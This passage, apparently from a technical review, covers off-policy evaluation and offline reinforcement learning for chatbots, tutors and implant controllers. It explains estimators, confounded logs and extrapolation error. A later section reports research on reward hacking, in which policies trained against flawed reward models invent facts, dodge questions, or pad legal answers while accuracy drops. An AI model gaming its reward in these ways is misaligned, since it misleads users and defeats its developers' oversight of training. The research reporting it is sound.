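$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t \hat r_t^{(i)} = G_i\Big) - C\sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(\hat r_t^{(i)}\big)\right]$$

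where $N$ is the number of sessions. The first term is largest when the discounted rewards add up to the human return. Many different sets of rewards would do that, so a second term, with weight $C$, narrows the choice:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r_t) = -\sum_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \log p\big(\hat r_t = (1-\gamma)\,G_j\big)$$

The set $\mathcal{J}$ contains the sessions with the most similar steps. A separate network measures similarity from a compressed description of each step, which it learns by reproducing the recorded situations, rewards and human returns. The penalty pulls $\hat r_t$ towards $(1-\gamma)G_j$, the constant reward that would add up to $G_j$ if a session never ended. This suits long sessions better than short ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these rewards add up to 95% of $G_j$ over 300 steps but only 11% over 12, so the two terms conflict in short sessions.

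The long sessions came from four people with Parkinson's disease whose implants stimulate the brain through electrodes. A policy adjusted the strength of the current every two seconds for at least ten minutes, within limits that clinicians had set. A designed reward penalised strong currents, which drain the battery, and high levels of a brain signal linked to the disease. The human return weighted the patient's satisfaction rating, from 1 to 10, at one half, and hand-grasp speed and tremor at a quarter each. Each patient tried six policies, for more than 100 minutes each.

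The designed reward predicted the human return poorly. Across each patient's six policies, the correlation between the two was between −0.28 and −0.60, so policies with higher designed rewards tended to have lower human returns. For all four patients, the policy with the lowest human return had the second-highest designed return. Gao and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to the designed rewards all being penalties, but this doesn't explain it, because adding a constant to every policy's total would make the totals positive without changing the correlation.

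The short sessions came from a university course in probability, where 1,288 students used a tutoring program over five years. For each of 12 problems, the program let the student work alone, offered hints or showed the full solution. The designed reward was 1 if the answer was at least 80% correct and the program had not shown the solution, and 0 otherwise. The human return was the student's improvement from an exam before the exercises to one after them, which is an outcome rather than a rating. In the fifth year, the correlation between designed reward and improvement was only 0.18.

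Gao and colleagues used data from 1,148 students in the first four years to estimate the results of four policies that the other 140 students used in the fifth year. The table compares estimates that assign the whole human return to the last step with estimates that use reconstructed rewards. The patient figures are averages over the four patients. Regret is the human return lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best policy, as a share of the best policy's return.

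| People and method | Mean error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, importance sampling | 0.66 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.040 → 0.045 |
| Patients, fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 → 0.34 | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.055 → 0.040 |
| Students, importance sampling | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0.80 | 0.36 → 0.41 |
| Students, fitted Q-evaluation | 0.98 → 0.59 | 0.40 → 0.47 | 0.41 → 0.41 |

Reconstruction reduced the error and improved the ranking in every row, but the choice of policy hardly changed. For the patients, there was little to gain because clinicians had already screened out risky policies and most of the rest were about equally good. One patient's human returns, for example, were between 229 and 240 for five policies and 186 for the sixth, so any of the five would have been within 5% of the best.

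The choice of policy mattered more for the students, because a regret of 0.41 means the chosen policy's benefit was 41% below the best one's. This can happen even when the ranking is good. With four policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking still gives a rank correlation of 0.8, but if those are the top two, the developer deploys the wrong policy. Each policy's actual result came from only about 35 students, so some of the apparent error may be noise in those results.

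Reconstruction didn't improve the estimates for every patient with every method. For one patient, the error of a density-ratio estimate rose from 0.45 to 0.87. A developer with a single batch couldn't detect this, because measuring the error requires the live results.

### Seven users of a health coach

Ozolcer and Bae used off-policy evaluation to study when their health-coaching bot should use tools such as web search, email or code that analyses data from the user's watch. The data came from seven students, who gave 280 ratings. Each policy was scored on a weighted total of satisfaction, tool success and engagement. Always using a tool scored 0.304, and never using one scored 0.044. Using tools only when a request seemed to need them scored 0.006, and adapting that rule to the user's health literacy scored 0.113.

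The policy that always used tools led only in the weighted total, which gave tool success a weight of 0.5 for users with high health literacy and 0.2 for the others. Its estimated satisfaction was slightly lower than without tools (−0.654 against −0.623 standard deviations), and its unweighted score for tool success and engagement was also lower (0.229 against 0.328).

The researchers also divided the students by health literacy and by self-efficacy (confidence in their ability to cope). For students with low literacy and high self-efficacy, always using tools lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.44 standard deviations, or roughly 1.3 stars. For those with high literacy and low self-efficacy, it raised estimated satisfaction by 0.53 standard deviations. In the other two groups, estimated satisfaction fell while the estimate for tool success and engagement rose.

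Seven students are too few to support conclusions about four groups. At least one group must have had only one student, so an apparent subgroup effect may be one person's taste. Even comparing two groups would take more than 60 people in each to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation. The subgroup estimates have no confidence intervals. The leading policy's interval, from 0.001 to 0.524, barely excludes zero, and it comes from resampling the 23 sessions. Sessions with the same student resemble one another, so the interval is little guide to how the policy would do with a new student.

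Nobody deployed any of the four policies to test the estimates. The pilot still gives a reason to check subgroups before releasing a policy with a good average, because a loss of 1.3 stars for some users would not have shown up in the average. A larger trial is needed to find out whether users with low literacy and high self-efficacy really dislike tools.

### When users choose the model

In the health-coach logs, replies that used a tool averaged 4.02 stars, and other replies averaged 4.38. The bot may have used tools mostly for harder questions, so the lower average doesn't show that tools annoy people. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a service lets users choose among several models.

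Suppose the shop offers a quick bot and a thorough one. Half its customers are relaxed and would give the quick bot 4.5 and the thorough bot 4. The other half are in a hurry and would give the quick bot 3 and the thorough bot 2.5. Every customer would rate the quick bot half a star higher. But if 80% of the relaxed customers and 20% of the hurried ones choose the thorough bot, its logged average is $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 2.5 = 3.7$, while the quick bot's is 3.3. Neither more conversations nor importance weights would correct this, because the log doesn't record who was in a hurry.

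Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small randomised experiment and the ability to replay the models are together enough to recover the true values. In the experiment, chance decides which model each user gets. Replay means running any of the models again on stored inputs to see what it would have written. Let $x$ be the input, $a$ the model, $M$ its output and $Y$ the user's rating. The experiment gives the average rating of an output $m$ to that input,

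$$r^*(x,m) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X = x,\, M = m,\, \text{experiment}\big]$$

and replay gives the outputs over which to average it:

$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \text{replay}(x,a)}\big[r^*(x,M)\big]$$

Averaging $q(x,a)$ over all inputs gives the model's overall value.

Randomisation makes a user's unrecorded mood independent of the model. The output depends only on the input and the model, so for a given input the mood is independent of the output too. The people who rated a particular output in the experiment are therefore a fair sample of everyone who sends that input, and $r^*$ doesn't have the bias found in the ordinary log. Neither formula uses the log, although including it can make the estimates more precise.

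The plain average rating of a model that took part in the experiment is already unbiased. Replay uses the same ratings more efficiently, because when two models sometimes write the same sentence, a rating of that sentence counts as evidence about both. The theorem covers only models in the experiment and outputs that the experiment could have produced. In practice almost every text is unique, so $r^*$ has to come from a fitted reward model, which, like any such model, is less reliable where ratings are few.

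The proof also assumes a single round, in which the user sends one input, the model answers and the user rates the answer. In a longer conversation, a customer in a hurry may write a curt second message, and the customer's mood then influences the bot's next reply. Replay can't correct for this, because the stored second message was written in response to the old bot's reply. Jin and Syrgkanis state that their assumption generally fails for repeated interactions, which include most support bot conversations.

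Their tests on real tasks used no human ratings. In one, 20 models summarised 48 news articles, a language model scored the summaries, and the researchers invented four types of user with different priorities. They drew from these scores to build the logs and experiments. With 2,000 logged scores and 20 from a randomised experiment, the best method that used the log fell 0.0128 per article short of always choosing the best model, and the experiment alone fell 0.0170 short. With 200 experimental scores, the experiment alone did slightly better (0.0121), and adding even a log of 20,000 scores gave no advantage.

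The other test used proposed fixes for software bugs, checked with program tests. The best estimation method depended on how much weight the reward gave to a fix working compared with it being small and tidy. A method that had learned from the log what tidy fixes look like did well only while tidiness counted for most of the reward. A developer therefore has to decide what users should get from the system before choosing how to combine a log with an experiment.

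### Two newer estimators for language models

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, deal with another common situation. People have judged an older model's answers, the new model's answers have no human judgments, and neither model's token probabilities are available. Language models can judge the new answers, but their judgments may be systematically wrong. The estimate corrects them with the errors they made on the older answers:

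$$\hat J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(g_i - \hat g(z_i)\big)$$

Here $\hat g$ is the automatic judgment, $\tilde z_j$ are the new answers, and $g_i$ is the human judgment of old answer $z_i$. The estimate has the same structure as doubly robust estimation, but the weights $w_i$ come from similarity of meaning instead of probabilities. A program turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The weights are then calculated by optimal transport, which brings the collection of old answers as close as possible to the new ones. In the method's simplest form, each old answer's weight is the share of new answers for which it is the nearest neighbour.

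Suppose automatic judges give the shop's new bot an average rating of 4.5. On old replies that humans also rated, the judges' ratings were 0.5 too high for the kind of reply that makes up 80% of the new bot's output, and 0.1 too high for the kind that makes up the other 20%. The correction is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42$, which lowers the estimate to 4.08.

This works only if the judges' errors are similar for similar texts, which is plausible for tone or length but less so for facts. Two replies that differ only in the delivery date are nearly identical as text, but if one date is right and the other wrong, a judge that can't look up the date will be correct about one reply and wrong about the other.

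Xiang and colleagues tested their method against human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They estimated how often users preferred a model's answers to those of a pool of opponents, using the majority vote of small language models as judges. The estimate was off by 0.029, or about 3 percentage points, for GPT-4 and by 0.013 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Doubly robust estimation with approximate weights was off by 0.130 and 0.093, respectively. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger judge used without any correction, was off by 0.153 and 0.228.

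The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, which also contains human preferences, the method's error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.088, compared with 0.125 for the doubly robust method, but it varied by 0.083 between repetitions. When the researchers replaced the measure of meaning with simple counts of words and word pairs, their method still had or tied for the lowest error in three of four comparisons on Chatbot Arena, so the gain there doesn't depend on a sophisticated measure of meaning. All the tests concern single answers, and Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

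For longer interactions, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, train a simulator, called a world model, on recorded sessions. The new policy acts, the world model generates what happens next, and the two alternate until the session ends. The world model is a diffusion model, which generates the whole next observation at once by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. In a simulator that writes word by word, an early mistake can distort the rest of the message. Errors can still build up from one step of the session to the next.

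The world model draws the next observation $o'$, given the history $h$ and the latest action $a$, from

$$\tilde q(o' \mid h,a) \;\propto\; p(o' \mid h)\; p(a \mid o',h)^{\omega}\; C(o')^{\eta}$$

The first factor reflects how common the observation is in the records, and the second reflects how well it fits the action just taken. The factor $C$ is larger when the new policy would probably take the same actions as the logging policy after the observation. The exponents $\omega$ and $\eta$ set the strength of the last two factors.

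$C$ can distort the simulation. Suppose half the customers react calmly to a question and half angrily. After a calm reaction, both the old and the new bot send a tracking link with probability 0.9 and offer a refund with probability 0.1. After an angry reaction, the old bot keeps these probabilities and the new bot reverses them. If one action remains, $C$ is the chance that the two bots choose the same action, which is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ for calm customers and $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ for angry ones. With both exponents at 1, 18% of simulated customers get angry instead of 50%.

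A real customer's reaction doesn't depend on which bot will answer next. With exact importance weights, which divide by the logging policy's probabilities, $C$ would equal 1 for every reaction. Liu, Xiong and colleagues leave out the division because they treat the logging policy as unknown, and they note that this keeps the simulation close to the records. But the simulation then shows too few of the situations where the new bot behaves differently, which developers most need to see. Setting $\eta$ to 0 removes the factor.

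Liu, Xiong and colleagues report that the method ranked policies accurately on several kinds of multi-step task. In their worked example, an online store called WebShop, the environment calculates the reward. Success there requires simulating a web page's responses realistically, which is easier than predicting how an annoyed customer will react and what rating will follow.

### How closely the records must resemble the new policy

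Jiang, Dai and colleagues used 402,038 conversations between human sellers and customers to train their flight-booking bots, but not to evaluate them. Human sellers almost always book the right ticket, so their conversations contain few of the mistakes that bots make. To evaluate the bots, the researchers collected conversations between people and similar bots.

Removing near-identical conversations from the flight-booking records left ENIGMA unable to give a reasonable estimate. The bots had learned much the same stock phrases, so this step removed most of the cancellations. In the small-talk test, removing near-identical conversations lowered the correlation more than discarding nine-tenths of the records at random did. Which conversations a log contains may therefore matter more than how many it contains.

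The researchers also cite an earlier automatic measure of dialogue quality that had the same weakness. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.37 when its records included the tested system and 0.13 when they didn't. Conversation length alone had a correlation of 0.27.

In the small-talk test, the largest errors were for the bots with the highest and lowest ratings, probably because few recorded conversations had such ratings. This is a problem for developers who hope their new bot is better than all the earlier ones. The flight-booking test did not show this pattern, and its estimates could be accurate even for a bot much better or worse than the recorded ones if it used similar language.

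The brain-stimulation records covered the new policies more easily because the action was a single number, the strength of the current, and part of the batch came from a controller that chose it at random within the permitted range. A few hours of random settings can cover a narrow range of currents, which no amount of random text could do for a chatbot's possible replies. Most of the other recorded policies achieved at most 60% of the human return of the policies under evaluation, yet reconstruction's average error was less than half that of importance sampling.

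When similarity is measured by meaning, a new reply only has to resemble a recorded one, not match it exactly. But if no recorded reply is similar, there is still no evidence for estimating how people would rate the new one. The good results with text so far are for systems whose replies resembled those already in the records, so they give little reason to trust an estimate for a bot that handles complaints in a way no earlier bot has tried.

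A developer with logs from several earlier bots can test how far to trust the method before relying on it. The developer hides one bot's ratings, removes conversations from the other bots' logs that nearly match that bot's own, and compares the estimate with the average rating its users gave. The most informative bot to hide is the one that differed most from the rest, since a redesigned bot will probably differ at least as much.

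## Why learning from a fixed batch favours replies that no user rated

A learning algorithm estimates the value of every reply it could send and chooses the one with the highest estimate. This choice favours replies whose estimates are too high, and the estimates are least reliable for replies that no user has rated.

### The best of a hundred guesses

Suppose the records lack 100 possible replies to the missing-parcel message, each of which customers would rate 3 on average. A model has to estimate their values from the ratings of other replies. Its errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Reply B now has enough ratings for its estimate of 4.5 to be accurate.

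The estimates for the 100 unrated replies, each worth 3, are right on average. But the largest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.5, so the highest estimate is about 5.5, above the top of the rating scale. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the 100 estimates is higher than B's, in which case the learned policy will send a reply worth 3 instead of B, which is worth 4.5.

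Capping the estimates at 5 wouldn't help, because a capped guess still beats B. More actions make the problem worse. The chatbots of Jaques and colleagues could choose from 20,000 tokens, and with that many options the largest error would average about 4 if the errors were independent. Real errors are less independent because a network gives similar replies similar values, so 20,000 tokens amount to fewer separate guesses.

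*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that a model gives to actions missing from its data. The paper lists three causes. First, the action may be absent from the batch, like reply C. Second, it may be so rare that the batch misrepresents what follows it. For example, if only two customers received a refund offer and both were patient, the records contain no sign that others get angry. Third, training may give so much weight to common actions that the model fits rare ones badly, as in the direct method.

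A small example from the same paper shows that extrapolation can fail even without noise. In the first of two situations, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and leads to the second, where action 0 earns nothing and leads back to the first. The batch contains only these two transitions, and the best policy alternates between them. The learning method estimates the value of an action untried in one situation from records of the same action in the other. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it gives action 1 a value of 5.26 and action 0 a value of 4.74 in both situations. The resulting policy always chooses action 1, which earns a reward once and nothing afterwards.

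An online learner makes similar mistakes but can correct them. In the example with 100 replies, about seven guesses lie above 4.5. If one rating of 3 were enough to bring a guess below 4.5, the bot would disappoint about seven customers and then return to B. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the policy to try actions it has little data on. Offline, no customer receives the reply, so it gets no rating and its estimate stays at 5.5.

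### How the error reaches replies that users did rate

Q-learning spreads the error to earlier replies. Suppose the bot asks for the order number and the customer supplies it. The best recorded reply at that point earns 4.5, but an unrated reply is estimated at 5.5. The Bellman optimality equation uses the maximum, so with $\gamma = 1$ the training target for the question is 5.5. The batch may contain thousands of examples of the question, and training pushes its value towards 5.5 in all of them.

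The error can be larger at the next step back. If the model's estimates for unrated alternatives to the question scatter around this new level, again with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 100 estimates is about 8. That then becomes the estimate for the message before the question.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express this as a bound. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the total error in an action's value after $k$ rounds of updating, and $\delta_k(s,a)$ the error newly made in fitting round $k$. Then

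$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Each round adds error to the discounted error of the worst next action. If no round adds more than $\delta$, the total can approach $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times $\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. In a conversation that ends, the number of remaining steps limits the growth even without discounting, so error can grow much less for a bot that chooses four whole replies than for one that chooses hundreds of tokens.

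### Identical data, worse policy

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate the value of actions and another to choose actions with high estimates. Each of three experiments compared an offline learner with the policy that had produced its data:

- A first policy learned for a million steps, with strong random noise added to its actions to create variety. A new learner then trained on the complete record.
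- Two learners trained at the same time, for a million steps, on the same growing record. Only the first one's actions, with milder noise, moved the robot.
- A fully trained policy supplied a million steps of expert behaviour.

Each experiment used five random seeds, with performance measured every 5,000 steps and averaged over ten test runs without noise. In all three experiments, the offline learner did much worse than the policy that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The second experiment is the most informative because the gap appeared in every trial even though both learners used the same algorithm and the same transitions. With the expert data, the offline learner soon switched to actions the expert had never taken, because it estimated their value to be higher.

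The algorithm learned well offline on two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. Only 5,000 steps of random actions were enough, because these tasks have so few possible situations and actions that random behaviour covers most of them.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) repeated the second experiment on 57 Atari video games. One learner played, and a passive learner with the same design but different initial weights trained on the same transitions in the same order. After 100 million steps, the two learners preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations, on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive learner greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates kept growing.

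The researchers then looked for the cause on four of the games. In one test, they gave the passive learner the active learner's training targets, so its own errors could no longer feed back through the Bellman update. This eliminated the overestimation, but the passive learner still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

Another test started with a copy of a network that already played well and trained it on games played by the network's own frozen policy. One version used ordinary regression on the final returns, with no Bellman update. The error on the recorded data fell as expected, but the copy learned inaccurate values for rare actions, and choosing the highest-valued action led to far worse play than the original policy.

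The Bellman update therefore amplifies the failure but is not its root cause. Even if training omits the update, the finished policy still chooses the reply with the highest estimated value. A shop runs the same risk if it trains a model only to predict final ratings and then sends the reply with the highest predicted rating.

Ostrovski and colleagues also measured how much of its own experience the passive learner needs. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play, and vanished at 50%. This is good evidence that the gap comes from a lack of feedback on the learner's own mistakes, though the experiments used games, where mistakes harm nobody.

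### A chatbot that asked only questions

The plain Q-learning bot of Jaques and colleagues shows the failure in conversation. Its reply to "hey, what's up?" began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting", and another reply included the phrase "you are so good for you". On scales from 1 to 7, people gave it an average of 1.30 for quality and 1.15 for diversity, so nearly everyone chose the lowest diversity rating. The language model from which training had started averaged 2.65 for quality and 4.05 for diversity.

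Extrapolation error can't be the whole explanation for the implausible phrases, although Jaques and colleagues attribute them to it because the batch contained no such language. Their bot asked only questions, in sentences of the maximum length. One of its rewards was for asking questions, so even perfectly accurate value estimates would have encouraged this habit.

### Reward models pushed beyond their data

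Many developers of language models avoid long-run value estimates. They train a reward model on human judgments and adjust the policy until its outputs score highly. The search for high scores then favours outputs that the reward model overrates. If true quality $X$ and the reward model's error $Z$ follow independent bell curves, and the errors average zero, only part of the apparent gain is real:

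$$\text{real gain} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)} \times \text{apparent gain}$$

The 100 unrated replies were all worth the same, so $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ was zero and none of the gain was real. If their true values had a standard deviation of 0.5, the reply with the highest estimate would have, on average, an estimated value of about 5.8 and a true value of about 3.6.

According to this formula, more optimisation can disappoint but never makes outputs worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that outputs do get worse. Human judgments would have cost too much for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. They used its verdicts on 90,000 pairs of outputs to train smaller reward models, optimised policies against the small models, and checked the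 results with the large one. They measured how far a policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio between the new policy's probability of an output and the starting policy's. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the true gain followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first curve applies to picking the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs and the second to reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. On the first curve, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers fitted this curve to results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

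People's judgments follow the same pattern. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimised policies to different degrees against a reward model and had labellers compare their summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

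Recent measurements with newer models confirm that true quality stops improving, though it does not always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against reward models built on the same two families, and measured true quality by the average score of two larger reward models. At the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in score was not matched by a gain in true quality. In one run this share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600, while true quality peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. The researchers attribute the plateau to a penalty for departing from the starting model.

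A flat average can hide serious damage. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details. When asked about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, the policies trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, though the starting models had already done so in 83% and 95%. The other reward model gave higher scores to replies that looked diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. The policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. The Llama policy's share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

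The loss can also be visible immediately. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's reward rose while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on 4, and its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. In an early check on 84 examples, accuracy had already fallen from 50% to 33% with the KL divergence below 0.01. Such a small change suggests that the reward was wrong about ordinary outputs, which is a different fault from extrapolation.

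The same problem occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second curve above fits these methods well. Fresh human judgments help because they cover the outputs the policy now produces, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each new round helps less than the one before.

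### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift can mean a change in the actions, in the situations those actions lead to, or in the users and their standards. More data from the same logging policy would help with some of these changes but not others.

| What changes | Example at the shop | Do more records from the old bot help? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The new bot offers refunds that the old one rarely or never offered | Only for replies the old bot sometimes sends |
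| Situations | Customers respond to the offer with questions no earlier bot received | Only for situations the old bot sometimes reaches |
| Users and standards | Customers now expect an answer within the hour | Only if the records are recent |

If the old bot sends a reply once in 10,000 conversations, a million records contain about 100 ratings of it. That is enough for a fairly precise estimate, but a reply that the bot never sends will have no ratings, however many records are collected.

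In Kumar and colleagues' experiments with expert data for a simulated running robot, the learned policy's estimated values were enormous, although its actual returns were negative. Enlarging the batch did not close the gap. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that standard algorithms did worse on Atari games than the single policy that produced their data.

More varied data can help when simply adding data does not. Ostrovski and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents learned well offline from an Atari agent's whole training history, 200 million transitions produced by a policy that kept changing. Their own learners trained on the most recent million transitions. Enlarging this replay buffer mostly delayed the passive learner's decline rather than preventing it.

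For reward models too, extra data of the same kind brings diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had a model with 70 billion parameters judge between 600 and 300,000 pairs of outputs, all written by one fixed policy. They trained smaller reward models on these judgments and recorded the largest true gain each could deliver. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 pairs would raise the gain by only 40%. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fits about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both formulas imply very slow growth. The researchers compare the task to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many random draws, which is much like choosing among the 100 replies.

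New data helps more than reusing old data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training a reward model four times on the same comparisons changed nothing, whereas four times as many comparisons helped substantially. However, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* finds that as the policy moves away from the outputs in the batch, the estimate of the reward model's parameters becomes inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data from the old policy would not bring them to the values that suit the new one.

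The shift in actions causes a shift in situations, which grows as the conversation gets longer. If one reply in ten is something the old bot would never have sent, only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of ten-reply conversations contain only replies the old bot might have sent. In the others, the bot has to answer messages that customers wrote in reaction to something new. Ostrovski and colleagues consider this drift central to the failure, because small errors in the estimates change the bot's behaviour, which leads to situations where the estimates are worse.

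The third shift can occur even if the policy stays the same. *Reward-on-the-Line* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service bot trained on British conversations that fails to understand American slang, and a legal assistant that picks up archaic phrasing from decades-old court transcripts. At the shop, suppose customers gave reply B an average of 4.5 last year but would give it 3.5 now that a competitor settles claims faster. A million old records would give a very precise estimate of last year's average. A hundred new conversations with the old bot would show the change, as long as it still sent B, but would provide no information about reply C.

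### Why a low training loss gives no warning

The training loss measures how well a model fits the ratings of the recorded replies. None of the ten conversations in the batch contains C, so a model that predicts 3 for A, 4.5 for B and 1 for C has the same loss as one that makes the same predictions for A and B but predicts 5 for C. The first model leads to a policy that sends B, and the second to one that sends C to everybody. A test set held out from the batch doesn't distinguish the two models, because it doesn't contain C either.

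A loss based on the Bellman equation can be low even when the values of recorded replies are wrong, because it measures whether an estimate agrees with the model's own estimate for the next step. If the model assigns a value of 5.5 to the question about the order number and also to the next reply it values most, the loss is zero, though customers would rate that next reply 3. Longer training does not fix this, and Ostrovski and colleagues found that more updates on the same data made the passive learner worse.

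Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a limited guide to how a reward model will perform in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation. But Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies with two reward models that each agreed with 79.8% of held-out judgments, and policies trained with one learned to invent facts while those trained with the other learned to avoid answering.

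Some failures can be detected without live users. An average rating can't exceed 5, for example, so an estimated value of 8 must be wrong. But learning can also fail without producing impossible estimates. Most of the 57 Atari games showed no strong overestimation, yet the passive learner still generally did worse than the active one.

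## Learning by weighting recorded responses by their ratings

A learner that searches all possible replies for the highest estimated value tends to pick one that nobody has rated. The methods in this section instead make each recorded reply more or less likely depending on its rating.

### From an estimate to an objective

The importance-sampling estimate of a policy's average rating can also serve as the quantity to maximise. Let $\pi_\theta$ be a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network:

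$$\hat J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Only the numerator of $w_i$ depends on $\theta$. The slope of a probability is the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the direction in which the estimate rises fastest is

$$\nabla \hat J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

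Each training step therefore makes the recorded replies more likely, in proportion to their ratings and importance weights.

In the shop's batch of ten conversations, a policy that sends B to a share $p$ of customers and A to the rest has an estimated value of $3(1-p) + 4.5p$, which is highest at $p = 1$, so the learner ends up always sending B. Reply C is missing from the batch, so it adds nothing to the estimate, as if every customer would rate it zero. Q-learning tends to make the opposite error and overrate missing replies.

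Maximizing the objective can still lead to a bad choice between A and B. In the unlucky batch with nine A's averaging 3 and one B rated 5, the estimate becomes $3.375(1-p) + 2.5p$, so the learner always sends A. This happens because A appeared more often than expected from its logging probability of 0.8, and each extra appearance adds to A's total.

### Logs that contain only the top output

Importance weights help only if the logging policy varied its replies, and commercial systems usually show just their most likely output. Every logged output then has a logging probability of 1, and the objective becomes

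$$\hat J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\, R_i$$

which no longer corrects for the logging policy's choices. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, cite a result by Langford and colleagues that learning from a log is impossible unless the logging policy explored enough. Kreutzer and colleagues credit a similar result to Strehl and colleagues. If the shop's bot had sent A to every customer with a missing parcel, the log would contain no more evidence about B than it does about C.

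Lawrence and colleagues reply that the inputs vary even with a fixed policy. A translation system renders the same German word differently in different sentences, and the same English phrase appears in many translations, so across the whole log the system has in effect tried alternative phrases. Chapelle and Li had similarly observed that in online advertising, differences among users and web pages provided enough variety to learn from.

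This argument assumes that ratings of a phrase in one context carry over to others. If the shop's bot apologises only to angry customers, apologies will get low ratings in the log even if calmer customers would like them.

Lawrence and colleagues tested the idea on two translation systems trained mostly on proceedings of the European Parliament. One had to adapt to German TED talks and the other to French news. Each system translated the new texts once, and the researchers logged its top translations. They used each translation's BLEU score in place of a user's rating. The table shows the gain in BLEU on test sentences.

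| Training | TED talks (start 22.76) | News (start 25.27) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised objective | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| With a reward model added | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| With the reward model's influence tuned | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Tuning on human translations | +2.82 | +2.81 |

Without using any human translations, the best method achieved about 70% of the possible gain on TED talks and 40% on news. When the researchers logged translations sampled from the system's distribution instead of only its top output, the best result on TED talks was hardly better, at +2.09. They concluded that logging only the top output is acceptable.

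That conclusion is too general for this evidence. The TED system had only 12 adjustable weights and the news system 14, so the learner had to apply what it learned from one sentence to all the others. A neural network with millions of weights can treat each sentence separately, so varied inputs help it less. BLEU scores are also far more consistent than customer ratings. In similar training at eBay, using customers' real star ratings brought no measurable improvement.

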